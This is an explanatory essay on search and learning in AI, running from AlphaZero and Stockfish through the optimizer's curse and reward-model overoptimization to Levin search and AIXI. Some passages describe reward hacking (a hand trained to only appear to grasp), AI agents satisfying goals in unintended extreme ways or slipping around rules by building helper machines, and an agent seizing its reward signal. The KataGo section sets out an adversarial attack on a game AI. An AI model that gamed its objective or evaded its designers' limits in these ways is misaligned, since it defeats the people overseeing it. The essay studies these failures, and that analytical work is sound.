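In 2017, the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that it won 28 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected that a fixed minute per move and a small memory had held Stockfish back. DeepMind then ran a 1,000-game match with three hours per player and 15 extra seconds per move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess,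 shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported that AlphaZero won 155 of these games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com report, Stockfish started to come out ahead only when it had 30 times as much thinking time as AlphaZero.

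AlphaZero uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Each step of the search, called a simulation, follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the program hasn't evaluated. A neural network then estimates the expected result of the game and gives each legal move a probability of being the right choice. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program on which DeepMind based AlphaZero, decided which move to follow at each turn by picking the one with the highest value of

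Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimate for the positions reached through that move so far, P is the probability the network gave the move, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. The search therefore favours moves that have gone well and rarely tried moves to which the network gave a high probability.

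Suppose the estimates run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, c is 1, and the search's leading move has settled at an average of 0.1. The network gives a sacrifice a probability of 0.001 and, after one trial, an estimate of −0.3. The search won't try the sacrifice again until 0.001 × √N / 2 exceeds about 0.4, which takes some 640,000 simulations, or 11 seconds at AlphaZero's speed. With unlimited time, the search would keep returning to every move. But in a real game, most positions deep in the tree get only a few visits, and a move there that the network gives a low probability may never be tried.

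After each game of self-play, the training program adjusts the network so that its estimates are closer to the actual result and its move probabilities are closer to how often the search tried each move. The network learns to guess immediately what the search took many simulations to find, so the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish, but it did not reduce computation by the same proportion. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and each position took about 67 microseconds of one chip's time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores and spent about 0.7 microseconds of one core's time on each position. Before the match, AlphaZero had also generated its training games on 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours. The four TPUs it used in the match would have needed 15 months to do the same work.

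Stockfish did not examine everything either. Silver and colleagues write that it combined alpha-beta search with unsound pruning, including a method that can fail in zugzwang. Both programs relied on heuristics. AlphaZero learned its own, and they were good enough to make up for examining a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish.

### Fast search with learned judgement

Stockfish has since adopted neural networks too, and Stockfish 16.1 removed the last of its handcrafted evaluation. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Its developers can train its network on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. For Stockfish 19, a Leela network rescored hundreds of billions of training positions.

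Stockfish beat Leela by 57½ points to 42½ in the final of a leading computer championship, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. That is a difference of about 53 rating points, which is modest given that Leela examines far fewer positions. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish also won the next season, its twelfth title in a row. Examining more positions still helps, especially when a fast program can also use judgement learned from a slower program.

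### Can a network play well without searching?

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without a search program. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining any replies.

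The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also found the complete solution to 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people often resign lost positions while programs play on, that ratings from games against people and programs may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. In one, a smaller version could force mate in three moves or five, and it played the longer mate because its scoring put both moves in the top category. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's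 top five moves when all of them seemed almost certain to win, so some moves in the network's games came from a search.

Another objection is that the network still depended on search, because its training data came from 24 years of calculation by Stockfish. The network learned to approximate the results but was still weaker than Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299, while Stockfish, given 50 milliseconds per legal move, was rated 2711.

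### Look-ahead inside the network

A network may also look ahead internally, even without a separate search program. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of this in Leela's network. They chose puzzles with a single best line that is hard to find without considering later moves. They then replaced the network's internal activity for one square with its activity from a slightly different position, and measured how much this changed its choice of move.

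Squares where pieces would land later in the solution had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. If the network had only recognised good first moves, those squares shouldn't have mattered so much. A simple program trained to read the network's internal activity could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't work out what algorithm the network uses or test whether it compares different lines of play. They also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, so the results may not apply to ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly from position to position.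 *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that it works on several possibilities in parallel.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences Leela's network learned in training can override its look-ahead. The paper studies "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network's middle layers favour the correct move but its final output is a different one.

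These studies make it harder to say that a network plays "without search", but they don't suggest that it searches exhaustively. Such a network does a fixed amount of computation for each position. There are about 64 billion lines seven turns ahead, so the network can represent only a tiny fraction of them.

### Trading search for training

Ruoss and colleagues also measured how much search adds to networks trained by self-play:

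| Program | Rating of its value network alone | Rating with 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

A small search adds a great deal when a good network guides it. A gain of 440 points means that Leela with search should score about 93 percent against its value network alone, even though 400 simulations are too few to examine every reply to every legal move, which would take 35 × 35 = 1,225.

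Training and search can partly replace each other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs like AlphaZero to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He found that each tenfold increase in training computation let a program reach the same strength with about 15 times less computation during play, until it was evaluating only one position per move.

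Jones used boards no larger than 9 by 9, so the exact figures may not hold for chess or Go. But training a program more so that it can search less makes economic sense, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Endgame tables go furthest in this direction, since a program does all the searching before the game starts, and they are always right, unlike a trained network, which is sometimes wrong.

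### What the Bitter Lesson says

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs through rewards), concluded from this history that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and simpler methods that can use more computation overtake these programs as computation gets cheaper.

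Sutton names two methods, search and learning. He doesn't say that programs should examine every possibility, and his examples from speech recognition and computer vision are mainly about learning. Even in Go, he says learning through self-play was important to the success.

With more computing power alone, an exhaustive search of chess could look only a few turns further ahead. A program that learns can also use the extra power to get better at choosing which lines to examine.

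Deep Blue is an awkward example for Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" because it needed a lot of handcrafted knowledge as well as search. Sutton does say that learning played little part in it. AlphaZero fits the lesson better because it learned its own chess principles from the rules.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Learning from self-play can take a program beyond human habits. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In the second game, its search helped it find a strong move that it estimated a person had only a one in ten thousand chance of choosing. Plaat writes that Go players now study AlphaGo's unusual moves for inspiration. But in the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given a one in ten thousand chance, and its search hadn't prepared it for that move. AlphaGo soon began playing badly and lost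 the game.

Researchers later found a more serious weakness in KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. They let this program query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and they trained it with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

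In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them, leaving no empty points next to them. The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attacking program doesn't otherwise play especially well, and people can copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

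More search reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play, the attacking program still won 72 percent of the time. With about 250 legal moves at each turn, there are 15.6 million ways to play the next three turns, so even this search had to skip most possibilities. KataGo used a network to choose what to examine. The network evaluated the ring incorrectly, and most of the search went to lines that it rated higher.

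Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They first trained a version of KataGo on positions showing the attack. It resisted the original attack, but a newly trained attacking program beat it 91 percent of the time. Next they ran nine rounds in which KataGo and its attacker took turns training against each other, and a new attacker still won 81 percent of games. Finally they replaced KataGo's network with a different type, in case the original design caused the weakness, and an attacker won 78 percent. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring trick.

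KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents had hidden this weakness, because self-play and human opponents rarely produced such positions. The researchers needed a large computer search to find the pattern, but once they had found it, a competent amateur could learn to understand and use it.

An attacking program could never beat a checkers program that plays from Schaeffer's proof, however long it trained. The proof has an answer to every legal reply, including moves that no sensible player would make.

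## Does examining more options always lead to better choices?

Examining more options can lead to a worse choice when the scores used to pick the best one are sometimes wrong, because each added option is another chance for a bad one to score well. A thief trying codes on a lock can only gain by trying more, since a wrong code never opens it. The Go program KataGo lost to a strong amateur because its network repeatedly misjudged one kind of position, but random errors can also cause a search to pick a bad option from thousands.

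### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagined choosing among three options that are all worth zero. The estimate of each option's value has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation one, so no single estimate is biased. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 options, the average disappointment rises to about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post.

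The effect is smaller when the options differ in value. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally published, and the chosen option is the best of the three 73 percent of the time. If the values are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and the chosen option is the best 98 percent of the time.

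Suppose 100 options have true values that follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator adds an independent error from the same distribution to each. The variances add up to 2, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest estimate averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. The true value and the error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of that estimate, and the true value of the option that looks best averages about 1.8.

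| Options examined | Apparent value of the best-looking option | Its true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

More search still helps here. Going from 10 options to 1,000 roughly doubles the true value of the chosen option, but it also doubles the amount by which that value falls short of the estimate.

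When both distributions are normal with a mean of zero, the expected true value of an option is its estimate multiplied by

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

In the table this factor is a half. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, it would be a fifth. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting every estimate in this way before choosing. This requires a prior, which is an assumption about how the true values vary. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the adjustment makes the expectations realistic but leaves the order of the estimates unchanged. If some are less reliable than others, it can also change which option is chosen.

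One commenter on the LessWrong post illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box was accurately labeled 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels had random errors of up to about 20 coins either way, and the highest label was 60. The box labeled 50 was therefore the best choice. Other commenters asked how anyone would know which prior to use in a real decision. The first commenter knew how the labels were produced, but an executive comparing investments also has to estimate the size of the errors.

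Examining more options can also lead to a worse choice if the evaluator occasionally makes a huge error. Suppose that one estimate in 1,000 is a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that gives a random option an enormous score. The chance of at least one blunder is 1 percent among 10 options and 63 percent among 1,000, and a blunder is practically certain among 10,000. When one occurs, the searcher picks that option, which is worth zero on average. With the other numbers as in the table, the average value of the choice rises from about 1.1 with 10 options to 1.6 with 100, then falls to 0.8 with 1,000 and almost nothing with 10,000.

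### Picking the best of many AI outputs

Developers of language models face this problem when they have a model write many answers and keep the one that scores highest. If a checker such as a proof assistant does the scoring, a wrong answer can't be selected. For most tasks, though, the score comes from a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of the chosen answer changes as the number of candidates increases. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers had the higher gold score. They then used a small model to pick the best of n answers and checked the gold score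 of that answer. As n increased, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's own score kept rising.

The gold score closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the language model normally writes, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The gold score peaks when d is α/2β and returns to its starting value when d is twice that. If the peak came at n = 1,000, for example, the answer that the small reward model scored highest out of about 50 billion would be no better than the first one. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Reward models that were larger or had more training data did better.

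The gold score would have kept rising if the errors had been normally distributed, as they are in the table above. Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score a very long answer highly even when the extra length no longer helps.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculated how much the reward model's training data limits the gain. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. To double the gain, developers would have to raise M to roughly its fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. They would also gain little by increasing n faster than the number of comparisons relevant to the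 question.

The researchers tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The square-root-of-log curve explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the best gain when the comparisons contained no mistakes, and slightly less when they did. A curve using log M instead of its square root often fitted almost as well, so the evidence that the gain grows slowly is clearer than the evidence for an exact formula.

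*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) looks at questions that have right and wrong answers. When many answers are sampled and the highest-scoring one is chosen, the result depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common among the very highest scores. Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. About 50 percent of the right answers and 31 percent of the wrong ones score above 1, but above 4 there are about 17 wrong answers for every right one. An evaluator can therefore give right answers higher scores on average and still select wrong ones when the sample is large.

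Gao's and Aouad's experiments both used a model in place of human judges, so they don't measure the mistakes people make. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp a ball, but it learned only to appear to grasp it.

### Exact search in translation

The reward model experiments sampled answers at random, whereas Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the highest-scoring of all possible translations. They studied neural networks that translate by giving each possible next word or part of a word a probability. A translation's score is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. With 32,000 possible pieces at each step, there are about 10⁹⁰ translations 20 pieces long, so programs normally use beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only a few of the highest-scoring beginnings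 at each step.

Stahlberg and Byrne replaced beam search, which prunes unsoundly, with sound pruning. Adding another piece to a translation always lowers its score, so once the program has a complete translation, it can discard every beginning that already scores lower than that translation. This let them find the top-scoring German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. The table compares their results with those of beam search and greedy search, which keeps only one beginning. BLEU measures how closely translations match human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

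| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the highest score | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 beginnings | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation contained no words. A translation's score is the product of the probabilities the network gives its pieces, so longer translations tend to score lower. If a good translation has 20 pieces and the network gives each a probability of 0.8, its score is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent. A network that gave a 2 percent probability to stopping immediately would score the empty translation higher. The top translation was empty most often for the longest sentences, including almost all of those with more than 40 pieces. A stronger network still gave its highest score to an empty translation for 25.8 percent of the sentences.

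Beam search worked because it usually missed these translations. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that translation quality, measured by BLEU, peaked when the search kept 10 partial translations at a time. With more, quality fell as the translations became too short.

The fault was in how the program scored translations. To correct for it, the researchers told the program the length of the human translation for a subset of the sentences. Exact search among translations of that length achieved a quality score of 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. But a program translating a new text wouldn't know the right length in advance. A common correction, dividing the program's score for each translation by its length, brought exact search to 36.4, still below ordinary beam search. These were 2019 networks, so we can infer little about later ones from the exact numbers. The experiment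 is unusual in separating the two causes of error, because exact search rules out search errors and any that remain must come from the evaluator.

### Game trees where deeper search plays worse

Looking further ahead usually helps a chess program, even though its evaluator makes mistakes. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several researchers found that simple mathematical models predicted the opposite.

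For example, suppose each position has two moves, and a winning player always has exactly one winning move. The evaluator correctly identifies the winner in 90 percent of positions, and its errors are independent. If White is losing, both of White's moves lead to positions that Black wins. A program that looks one move ahead will wrongly rate White as winning if the evaluator is wrong about either one, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If White is winning, the program will miss the win only if the evaluator is wrong about the winning move and right about the losing one, and the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent.

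Repeating this calculation gives the error rates for deeper searches:

| Turns ahead | Errors when the player to move is losing | Errors when the player to move is winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 26% | 27% |
| 6 | 35% | 38% |

Minimax treats each evaluation as certain, so every time it chooses between moves, an error at the bottom of the tree can become an error higher up.

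Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, for an infinite class of game trees, searching deeper makes the choice of move increasingly random. As the search deepens, all the moves at a decisive position become more likely to get the same score, and the program then has to pick one at random. This effect stops once the search reaches the end of the game, where the program no longer needs an evaluator.

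In chess, unlike in these models, positions one move apart usually have similar values, so a program that has won a queen will normally be ahead in most of the positions that follow. The evaluator also becomes more reliable as the search reaches positions where one side has a decisive advantage. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) uses a model in which positions have a range of values instead of being simply won or lost, and finds that modelling the evaluator's errors appropriately is enough to remove the problem. *On Game Graph Structure and Its Influence on Pathology* (Nau, 1983) likewise finds that changing the structure of one of the problematic kinds of game removes the problem.

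The problem also occurs outside artificial games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) reported that a shallower search also works better in some situations in chess endgames, the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. *Thinking Too Much* investigates the same effect in programs that find routes across the maps of commercial computer games, where there is no opponent. Researchers have also constructed games in which a standard form of Monte Carlo tree search gets worse as it looks further ahead. The effect is rare in ordinary chess because of the properties of chess and its evaluators, so we can't assume it will be rare in an unfamiliar domain.

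### Rules that fit by luck

Learning from examples is also a search for a rule that fits the data. Suppose a program has records of 20 patients and looks for a rule that predicts who has a disease. A rule that is unrelated to the disease and equally likely to be right or wrong about each patient has about a one-in-a-million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of being right about all 20. A program that tries 100 such rules will almost certainly find none that fits perfectly, but a program that tries ten million will find about ten, and these will do no better than chance on the next patient.

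Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, found this effect in many real data sets, where a more extensive search found rules that predicted new cases less accurately. Sound pruning doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the search reach the same rule faster. They proposed starting with a narrow search and widening it in stages until a stopping rule applied, which often gave more accurate predictions than either a narrow search or a moderately wide one. Webb (1996), in *A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules*, compared a heuristic method with a program that learned and used every possible rule, and found that the heuristic method made more accurate predictions.

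Whether a wider search does harm depends on how the program scores the rules. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) found that exhaustive search improved predictions under two simple scoring formulas and worsened them under more complex ones. The formulas that worked well in a narrow search usually gained nothing from a wider one. A narrow search needs a score that shows which rules are worth developing further, while an exhaustive search needs one that shows which finished rule will predict best. Janssen and Fürnkranz therefore recommend separate scores for deciding which rules to develop and for choosing the final rule.

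### Does it help to ignore information?

In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used a similar argument to defend human heuristics. They argued that people can sometimes predict better by ignoring part of what they know, even when they have time to consider all of it.

One of their main examples is take-the-best, a rule for deciding between two options, such as which of two cities is larger. It goes through the available clues in order of reliability, for example whether each city is a capital or has a team in the top football league, and decides by the first clue on which the cities differ. Multiple regression instead uses all the clues and calculates the best weight for each. Gigerenzer and Brighton reported a comparison of the two methods on 20 data sets. On the data used to set its weights, regression was right 77 percent of the time and take-the-best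 75 percent. On new data, take-the-best was right 71 percent of the time and regression 68 percent.

They explained this by dividing the error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a method makes on average across many samples of data. Variance is how much its predictions change between samples, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A flexible method has low bias because it can fit almost any pattern. With little data, though, it also fits chance patterns in the sample, which makes its variance high. Take-the-best has fewer ways to fit the data, so its predictions change less between samples. When data are scarce, this lower variance can matter more than a higher bias.

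The psychologists Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love accepted that simple heuristics can beat regression but disagreed about the reason. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), they built statistical models that combine all the data with a prior about the weights. These models behave like ordinary regression when the prior is as weak as possible. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, they come to behave like take-the-best or like tallying, a heuristic that counts the clues in favour of each option and weights them equally. In all their simulations, a prior between these extremes gave the best predictions. They concluded that discarding information is never optimal, and that heuristics do well when their built-in assumptions suit the problem.

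This reply weakens the case for heuristics as a lasting human advantage over machines. A machine with enough computing power can keep all the clues and give the less reliable ones less weight, much as Smith and Winkler recommended for uncertain estimates. But Parpart, Jones and Love set aside how much computation each method needs, so their result doesn't show that a person with a minute to decide should use anything more complicated than take-the-best. The machine also needs a prior that suits the problem. A wrong prior can do as much harm as a wrong heuristic, and examining more candidates won't correct it.

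### Options that satisfy the goal in unintended ways

Some evaluators measure exactly what their designers specified, but the designers left out something that mattered. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Edge instantiation* that the highest-scoring option will then tend to be an extreme one that the designers would never have wanted.

An early proposal for making AI safe was to train it to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI could get the highest score by filling space with microscopic smiling faces. Making the faces smaller would let it produce more of them from the same amount of matter. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unmentioned features to extreme values.

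Setting a modest target may not solve the problem. Suppose an agent has to put at least four buckets of water in a cauldron and gets no credit for adding more. It could still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by building other machines to refill the cauldron if something goes wrong. If its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it could build small machines that move the rest.

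*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the pattern behind such failed repairs. When designers exclude an unwanted option that a search has found, the next-best option is likely to be a very similar one that the new rule narrowly fails to cover. An AI forbidden to make people happy by giving them heroin might find another chemical with the same effect. The article compares this to people who obey the letter of a new law but keep doing almost what it was meant to stop.

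According to the article, this trouble doesn't arise in every search. In tic-tac-toe, people can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square does the same job as the centre, so a rule against playing there has no loophole. Chess has too many positions to check, but its rules define exactly which final positions are wins. The trouble arises when the possibilities are too varied to list and nobody can state precisely what counts as success. In the article's view, most real-world problems are like this.

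Both articles rely on imagined cases, and Yudkowsky calls edge instantiation a hypothesis, but the translation experiment provides a small real example. When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded all translations shorter than a quarter of the original sentence, exact search often returned translations 30 to 50 percent as long as the original, because these short translations still had the highest scores.

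Yudkowsky suggests that designers could make the score cover everything people care about, limit how hard the AI optimises, or have it avoid large effects on the world, but he considers all of these unsolved problems. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends letting an AI choose only among kinds of action that people have approved, rather than any they haven't forbidden. That would rule out many harmful options nobody had thought of, but also any good ones that only a wider search would have found.

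## Could an agent in an open world consider everything?

Unlike a chess program, an agent in an open world, where new objects, people and problems can turn up, doesn't start with a list of legal moves. Theorists have nonetheless defined agents that would consider every possibility a computer can describe. These agents would need a far more powerful computer than anyone could build, and even then they would have to learn some things by trying them.

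### Running every program

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to search for an answer by running every possible program. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces the idea with two algorithms for the same problem. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either one finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search extends this to all programs:

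1. It gives each program a share of the computer's time that halves with every added bit of length. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, and an 11-bit program gets 1/2,048.
2. Whenever a program produces an answer, it checks whether the answer is correct.
3. It stops at the first correct answer.

Any method someone might invent, including its heuristics, is itself one of the programs that Levin search runs. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that if a program of l bits solves the problem, Levin search takes at most 2^l times as long as that program needs to find the answer and check it. Suppose the program needs a microsecond. If it is 20 bits long, Levin search will finish within about a second. If it is 100 bits long, about as much as a dozen typed characters, the search could take 4 × 10¹⁶ years.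 Levin search also requires a fast checker, and like the British Museum algorithm, it runs forever if there is no answer.

Hutter devised an algorithm that avoids the enormous factor. It searches through proofs for programs proven to solve the problem within some time limit, and runs the one with the lowest limit. On large enough problems, it takes about five times as long as the best such limit. But finding the proofs adds a fixed number of steps that is exponential in their length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's bound on this number is more than 10³⁰². He adds that the algorithm doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

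Knowing something about the problem can shorten the search, but only by a limited amount. Silva (2026) studies searches for a program that generates a given sequence in the preprint *The program is still there*. If the only information a search gets about each candidate is its score, then under certain conditions each bit of built-in knowledge can at most halve the number of candidates left to try.

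In one of Silva's examples, the program contains a hidden binary number, and every wrong guess scores zero. If the number has 30 digits, a search guided by score needs about 537 million guesses on average. A method that uses the program's structure can calculate the number from the first term of the sequence. However, Silva proves that his method for inferring structure is fast only because it misses some programs. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers assume, every method that runs in polynomial time must also miss some short, fast programs.

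### AIXI

Levin search needs someone to state the problem. AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines mathematically, is an agent that also has to find out what kind of world it is in. In each cycle, it acts and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It treats every possible program as an account of how the world produces these, and chooses its next action as follows:

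1. It discards the programs that don't fit everything it has observed so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every added bit of length, so simpler accounts of the world count for more.
3. For every possible plan, it works out the reward that each program predicts, and takes the weighted average.
4. It performs the first action of the plan with the highest average.

Suppose only three programs remain, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits, so their weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1. If AIXI opens a door, the shortest program predicts a reward of 1 and the others predict 0, so the weighted average is 32/41, or about 0.8. If it waits, the shortest program predicts 0 and the others predict 5, so the weighted average is 45/41, or about 1.1. AIXI therefore waits, even though opening the door is better according to the most probable program.

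Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that no agent earns more reward than AIXI when the rewards are averaged over all computable worlds using these weights. Another agent may still do better in a particular world. The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Bennett (2025) objects in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that a suitable choice of language can make any agent optimal by this standard. Theorists often answer that translating between languages adds only a fixed length to every program, so the choice stops mattering in the long run. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice.

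No computer can run AIXI, because that would require solving the halting problem. Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, considers only agent programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle. Before it starts, it checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their future reward. In each cycle, every remaining program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

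AIXItl does at least as well, by Hutter's measure, as any program it keeps. It can miss a program that acts well if no short enough proof justifies the program's estimates. Each cycle takes about t × 2^l steps, so the factor 2^l is again about 10³⁰ for programs of up to 100 bits, and about 10²⁴⁰⁸ for programs of up to one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. Going through the proofs takes even longer, because they are usually much longer than the programs.

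Hutter writes that AIXItl's method is inferior to human thinking only in the time it needs, not in the quality of its output. But that is a major weakness if, as Newell and Simon thought, the task of intelligence is to keep search from growing exponentially.

### Why study agents that nobody can build?

Theorists study such agents partly to separate problems that need more computing power from problems that nobody understands yet. The AI Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* argues that people who can't say how to solve a problem even with infinite computing power are confused about what solving it involves. It gives the example of Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that a famous chess-playing machine must have a person inside, partly because chess moves don't follow from one another with the certainty of steps in a calculation. He was right about the person, but he didn't know that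 a machine could search a tree of moves. In 1950, Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time would play perfectly. It took another 47 years to build a machine that could beat the world champion in a match, but programmers knew they were trying to approximate that perfect play.

Hutter applies the same test to AI. Unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play chess perfectly, but not to drive a car or survive in nature, because those problems are hard even to define precisely. He proposed AIXI as such a definition. Yudkowsky (2015) describes AIXI as a central example in work on giving AI the right goals. For instance, theorists use it to study whether an agent that maximises a reward signal would seize control of the signal. AIXItl is useful for similar reasons. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* notes that theorists can sometimes avoid the mathematical pitfalls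 of infinite cases by assuming a vast but finite computer.

A solution that assumes unlimited computation can leave out the hardest part of a practical solution, choosing what to compute. Shannon's perfect player was a good guide to Deep Blue, which also searched a tree of moves, but AIXI has so far had less influence on working systems. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern engine. They write that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every domain except toy problems, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

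### An agent inside its world

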